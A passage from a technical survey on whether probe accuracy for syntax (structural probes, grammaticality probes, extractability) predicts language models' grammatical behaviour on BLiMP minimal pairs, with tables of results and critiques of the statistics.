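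Nearly all the features that mattered mark plural nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov suggest that the models treat the singular as the default and mark only the plural. A probe with two labels, singular and plural, would not reveal this asymmetry.

Pythia also marks plural nouns with some features that can be changed without affecting the verb. A probe could predict number well from these features, even though they play no part in agreement.

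Changing a feature can also wrongly suggest that a model uses it. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that setting one feature in Pythia to a high value at the end of a sentence made the model strongly favour plural verbs. But in ordinary sentences like "man that the dog sees", this feature follows the number of "dog", so Pythia can't be using it to make the later verb agree with "man". Changing a feature shows how a model would respond to the new value, but the model may never produce that value on its own. They therefore also recommend checking that a feature takes clearly different values in unaltered singular and plural sentences.

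## Probe accuracy and grammatical behaviour

Researchers use erasure experiments to test whether a model uses a property, but they have struggled to remove one property without damaging others. It is easier to test whether models with better probe scores also follow the rules of grammar more reliably. Researchers can test many models on both their vectors and their output, then compare the results. A positive correlation would not prove that the models use the probed property, since a better-trained model might do well on both tests for unrelated reasons. But if there is no correlation, probe scores are a poor guide to which models handle grammar well.

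### Minimal pairs and BLiMP

A minimal pair consists of two nearly identical sentences, only one of which is acceptable, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. The test uses pairs because a sentence's probability also depends on its length and vocabulary. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical but almost certainly more probable than a long, grammatical sentence about something unusual. These influences mostly cancel out within a minimal pair.

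*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) is the standard English collection, with 67 sets of 1,000 pairs covering 12 areas of grammar. Programs generated the sentences from templates that linguists wrote. A model's score is the percentage of pairs it gets right, so guessing scores 50%. An encoder like BERT does not assign a probability to a whole sentence, so researchers usually hide each word in turn and add up the log-probabilities it gives the hidden words.

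The table compares GPT-2 with individual people and with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four. Negative polarity items are words like "ever" that need a suitable context, such as a negation. Island effects are limits on which part of a sentence a question can be about.

| | All pairs | Subject-verb agreement | Negative polarity items | Island effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
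| 5-gram model | 61.2 | 60.3 | 45.5 | 57.2 |
| GPT-2 | 81.5 | 89.0 | 78.9 | 70.6 |
| People | 88.6 | 90.9 | 88.1 | 84.9 |

The 5-gram model's low score suggests that a model cannot solve BLiMP using short word sequences alone. But a high score does not prove that a model has learned a general rule. GPT-2, for example, scored 22 points lower on subject-verb agreement when a noun of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb. Warstadt and colleagues therefore advise testing each rule with several kinds of sentence pair.

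### The structural probe

Many BLiMP pairs depend on how words are linked in a sentence's dependency tree. In "Sarah bought herself a book", "Sarah", "herself" and "book" all depend on "bought", and "a" depends on "book". "Sarah" is therefore one link from "bought", two from "book" and three from "a".

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, introduced the structural probe to recover these distances. It learns its matrix $B$ by minimising

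$$\sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big|\, d_T(w_i, w_j) - \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \Big|,$$

where $d_T$ is the distance in the tree and $|s|$ is the number of words in sentence $s$.

The example shows why squaring the distance between vectors helps. "Sarah", "herself" and "book" are each one link from "bought" and two links from each other. Without squaring, two words at distance 1 from "bought" could be 2 apart only if they were on exactly opposite sides of it, and three words cannot all be opposite each other. With squaring, the three words only need to lie at right angles to each other from "bought", which puts them $\sqrt{2}$ apart and makes the squared distance 2.

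The attachment score is the percentage of true links, ignoring direction, that appear in the tree rebuilt from the predicted distances. If the probe links "a" to "herself" instead of "book", it gets three of the four links right and scores 75%.

Hewitt and Manning's probe scored 82.5 on BERT (large) and 77.0 on ELMo. Linking each word to the next one scored 48.9, and an untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's context-free vectors scored 59.8.

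Tree distance might matter for behaviour because a model that represents it could use it to make a verb agree with the right noun. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", "vase" is next to the verb, but the subject, "prints", is closer to the verb in the tree.

### A comparison of 32 models

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether models with better attachment scores also do better on BLiMP. They used 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, of which 21 were decoders, 7 were encoders and 4 were encoder-decoders.

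They trained three syntax probes on the Penn Treebank, with dependency trees from an automatic parser:

- **Structural probe.** This is Hewitt and Manning's probe, with $B$ limited to 256 dimensions.
- **Orthogonal probe.** This variant rotates the vectors and rescales each dimension.
- **Head-word probe.** For each word, this probe picks the word it depends on, so the direction of the link counts.

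To reduce the influence of word identity, they subtracted each word's layer 0 vector before probing. They picked the best layer by its score on the treebank, then ran the probes on BLiMP's acceptable sentences. Finally, they fitted a line across the models,

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \varepsilon,$$

where $y$ is a model's BLiMP accuracy and $x$ is its attachment score.

A model whose vectors are better in general might do well on both measures. To check for this, they also trained a control probe to predict the distance between the GloVe vectors of two words with the same part-of-speech tag. GloVe vectors ignore context, so this task requires no knowledge of the sentence's structure. The table gives the results for BLiMP as a whole.

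| Probe | Slope $\beta_1$ | p-value | Adjusted $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, on the structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, on the head-word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

The structural probe's slope means that models with attachment scores 10 points higher score 1.3 points higher on BLiMP on average, but this relationship is weak and not statistically significant. The only significant result in the table comes from a control probe unrelated to syntax.

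Agarwal and colleagues then divided BLiMP into 13 areas of grammar and looked at each separately. The syntax probes gave significant results only for anaphor agreement, the choice between forms like "themselves" and "herself". The p-values, corrected for the number of areas, were 0.019 for the structural probe and 0.002 for the orthogonal probe. The structural probe's slope for subject-verb agreement was −0.108, which is not significant and has the wrong sign.

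The researchers are wary of the anaphor result because the control probe significantly predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms, such as "broke" and "broken", for no obvious reason. An isolated correlation may therefore mean little. But the control probe does not explain the anaphor result, since adding it to the regression left the structural probe's slope almost unchanged, at 0.168.

They also compared the probe and the model on individual sentences. In the sentence about the vase, the critical link is between "prints" and "aggravate". On three of four difficult test sets, whether the probe found the critical link matched whether the model judged the pair correctly in only about 40 to 60% of cases for most models.

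Another test compared the attachment scores of sentences within each model. Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets had at least five models with significantly higher attachment scores for the pairs they judged correctly.

### How much the null result rules out

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that probing for syntax "does not at all predict" performance on grammar tests, but their data are less decisive. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.04 to 0.30 for the structural probe's slope. At the upper end, every 10 extra points of attachment score would go with 3 extra points on BLiMP, which would be useful for comparing models.

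With 32 models, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation is at least about 0.48. The correlation for the structural probe was about 0.28. The models are not independent, since they include four sizes of GPT-2, four of Pythia and five versions of Llama, so the effective sample is smaller than 32.

The results for individual areas also reflect more than noise. Without the correction for testing 13 areas, the structural probe would have significant slopes in five of them, while chance alone would be expected to produce fewer than one. Three of the slopes are positive (anaphor agreement, binding and negative polarity items) and two are negative (ellipsis and the fit between a verb and the meaning of its arguments). The negative slopes are hard to reconcile with the idea that encoding syntax better in the vectors leads to better grammatical behaviour. Similarities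 within model families might explain some of this pattern.

Three of the seven encoders are ELECTRA discriminators, which learn to detect replaced words instead of predicting missing ones, so it is unclear what their sentence probabilities measure. A few outliers can change a regression on 32 models.

The match rate of 40 to 60% is also less damaging than it looks. If a model judges 90% of pairs correctly and the probe finds the critical link in half of the sentences, the match rate must be between 40 and 60%, however strongly the two are related. A better test would compare the model's accuracy when the probe finds the link and when it does not.

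Comparing sentences within each model keeps differences in overall quality between models from affecting the results. However, the attachment score counts every link in the sentence, while a minimal pair may depend on just one. A model that judges nearly all pairs correctly also leaves few errors to compare.

A comparison across models can miss a property that every model uses. If all 32 models represented the subject equally well, their probe scores would be equal and could not correlate with anything. Yet erasing that information might ruin subject-verb agreement in all of them. The results are therefore a good reason not to rank models by attachment score, but they are not evidence that models do not use syntactic structure.

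In their review, Graichen and colleagues found a broader mismatch between probing and behaviour. Across published BLiMP results, the median accuracy was above 85% for every kind of agreement, but below 75% for areas closer to meaning, including binding, negative polarity items and quantifiers. But the share of probing studies that reported success varied little across kinds of syntax. They see this as further evidence that successful probing is not a reliable measure of how well a model represents or uses syntax.

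This comparison is between accuracy scores and researchers' verdicts of success, mixed results or failure. If probes can recover something about every phenomenon, most studies will report success even when their scores differ widely. The mismatch may therefore come partly from how the review recorded the probing results.

### Probing for grammaticality

A dependency tree is only part of what makes a sentence grammatical, so probing for grammaticality directly may be more informative. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* does this with linear probes that use only the vector at the end of the sentence. The probes learn from 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books, along with copies in which a program has inserted, deleted or shuffled a few words. They never see BLiMP during training.

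The table compares the probe with sentence probability on BLiMP pairs. It gives 95% confidence intervals for accuracy, rounded to whole percentages.

| Model | Sentence probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 79–80 | 80–81 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79 | 84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78 | 84–85 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 77–78 | 85 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 75 | 86–87 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 75 | 88 |

The probe is more accurate overall than sentence probability in every model, though only slightly in OLMo-3-7B. The difference varies by area of grammar. In Gemma-2-9B, the probe scores 95% on subject-verb agreement, compared with 83% for probability, but it scores lower than probability on ellipsis (74% compared with 82%).

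The models with the best probe scores have the lowest probability-based accuracy. This is consistent with doubts about using probes to rank models, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only six models in three families.

The probability scores are also suspiciously low. All six are below GPT-2's 81.5% in the original BLiMP paper, even though GPT-2 is smaller than any of these models. The newer study scores sentences by average log-probability per token rather than the total, but this does not explain the low scores, because the study reports that averaging works better. The probe's advantage may be smaller with a stronger baseline.

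Still, the probe measures more than how likely a sentence is. Its scores correlate with sentence probability at only 0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP. When both sentences are grammatical, it is also worse than probability at telling a plausible one ("The actor won the award") from an implausible one ("The actor won the battle").

*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) finds a less consistent advantage for probes. A probe that labels each sentence separately using a fixed threshold generally does worse than probability does on pairs. When the probe only has to score the better sentence of each pair higher, it does up to 13.4% worse than probability in some models and up to 6.9% better in others. The probe's advantage tends to increase with model size (a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of size).

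These studies suggest that, at least in some larger models, grammatical sentences can be identified more accurately from a model's vectors than from its probabilities. A model with low accuracy on minimal pairs may therefore still encode the information. But neither result shows that a model uses the distinction when it generates text.

### Competing features in fine-tuned models

The best evidence that extractability is linked to behaviour comes from fine-tuning. BERT models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another can wrongly accept that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the sentences share all their words. Yet probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's vectors with over 90% accuracy.

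Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, studied when a model learns the correct rule instead of a shortcut like word overlap. They fine-tuned models to recognise grammatical sentences, using data in which a grammatical rule and a shortcut initially gave the same answer. In one case, the rule was that the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut was that the noun just before the verb is singular:

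- **Both rule and shortcut:** "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman."
- **Shortcut only:** "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman."

The initial training set had 2,000 sentences, half with both features and half with neither. Lovering and colleagues then added counterexamples, which were ungrammatical sentences that had only the shortcut, and measured how many the model needed before it followed the rule almost perfectly. They repeated this for 20 combinations of rule and shortcut, covering agreement, negative polarity items and questions or clauses with a missing object.

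They measured how easy each feature was to extract by its description length, which is shorter for a feature that a classifier learns quickly. The relative ease of the rule is

$$\frac{\mathrm{MDL}(\text{shortcut})}{\mathrm{MDL}(\text{rule})}.$$

The table shows how strongly two measures correlate with the share of counterexamples a model needed. A negative correlation in the middle column means models needed fewer counterexamples when the rule was relatively easy to extract.

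| Model | Relative ease of the rule | Description length of the rule alone |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.08 |

When the rule was easier to extract than the shortcut, models tended to learn the rule even without counterexamples. The description length of the rule alone predicted this much less well. This may help explain why Agarwal and colleagues found so little, since an attachment score measures how well a probe recovers syntax but not how easily the model can use a competing cue, such as the nearest noun.

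However, Lovering and colleagues let the whole network change while measuring description length, so their results do not directly show that ordinary probes, which use frozen representations, predict behaviour. For the rule, the classifier also had to distinguish sentences with both features from sentences with only the shortcut, which is the same distinction the model learns from the counterexamples during fine-tuning. Part of the correlation may simply mean that a model that learns a distinction quickly in one training run also learns it quickly in another.

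They acknowledge they have not shown that easier extraction causes a model to adopt a feature, and suggest testing this by first training a model on another task that makes the feature easier to extract. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports a similar preference for easily extracted features when models learn from rewards instead of labelled examples.

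### Parts of speech, chunks and supertags

None of these experiments compares part-of-speech, chunk or supertag probes with a model's grammatical behaviour. The dependency probes recover links between words, and the grammaticality probes classify whole sentences. The review's count of successful probing studies includes studies of parts of speech, but BLiMP has no matching category.

Penn Treebank tags contain some of the information that BLiMP tests, since they distinguish singular from plural nouns and "disgust" from "disgusts". But good encoders differ little in overall accuracy on these tags, so a probe limited to the noun and verb forms involved in agreement might reveal more. The erasure experiments remain more direct evidence of whether encoders use part-of-speech information.

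Chunks are less relevant to agreement. They separate "The prints" from "every vase", but they do not show which is the subject.

Supertags leave out agreement too, but they record which arguments a verb takes, which matters for recognising that "Rose wasn't disturbing Mark" is grammatical and "Rose wasn't boasting Mark" is not. A useful experiment would compare supertag accuracy on verbs with accuracy on such pairs, across models and across individual verbs within a model.
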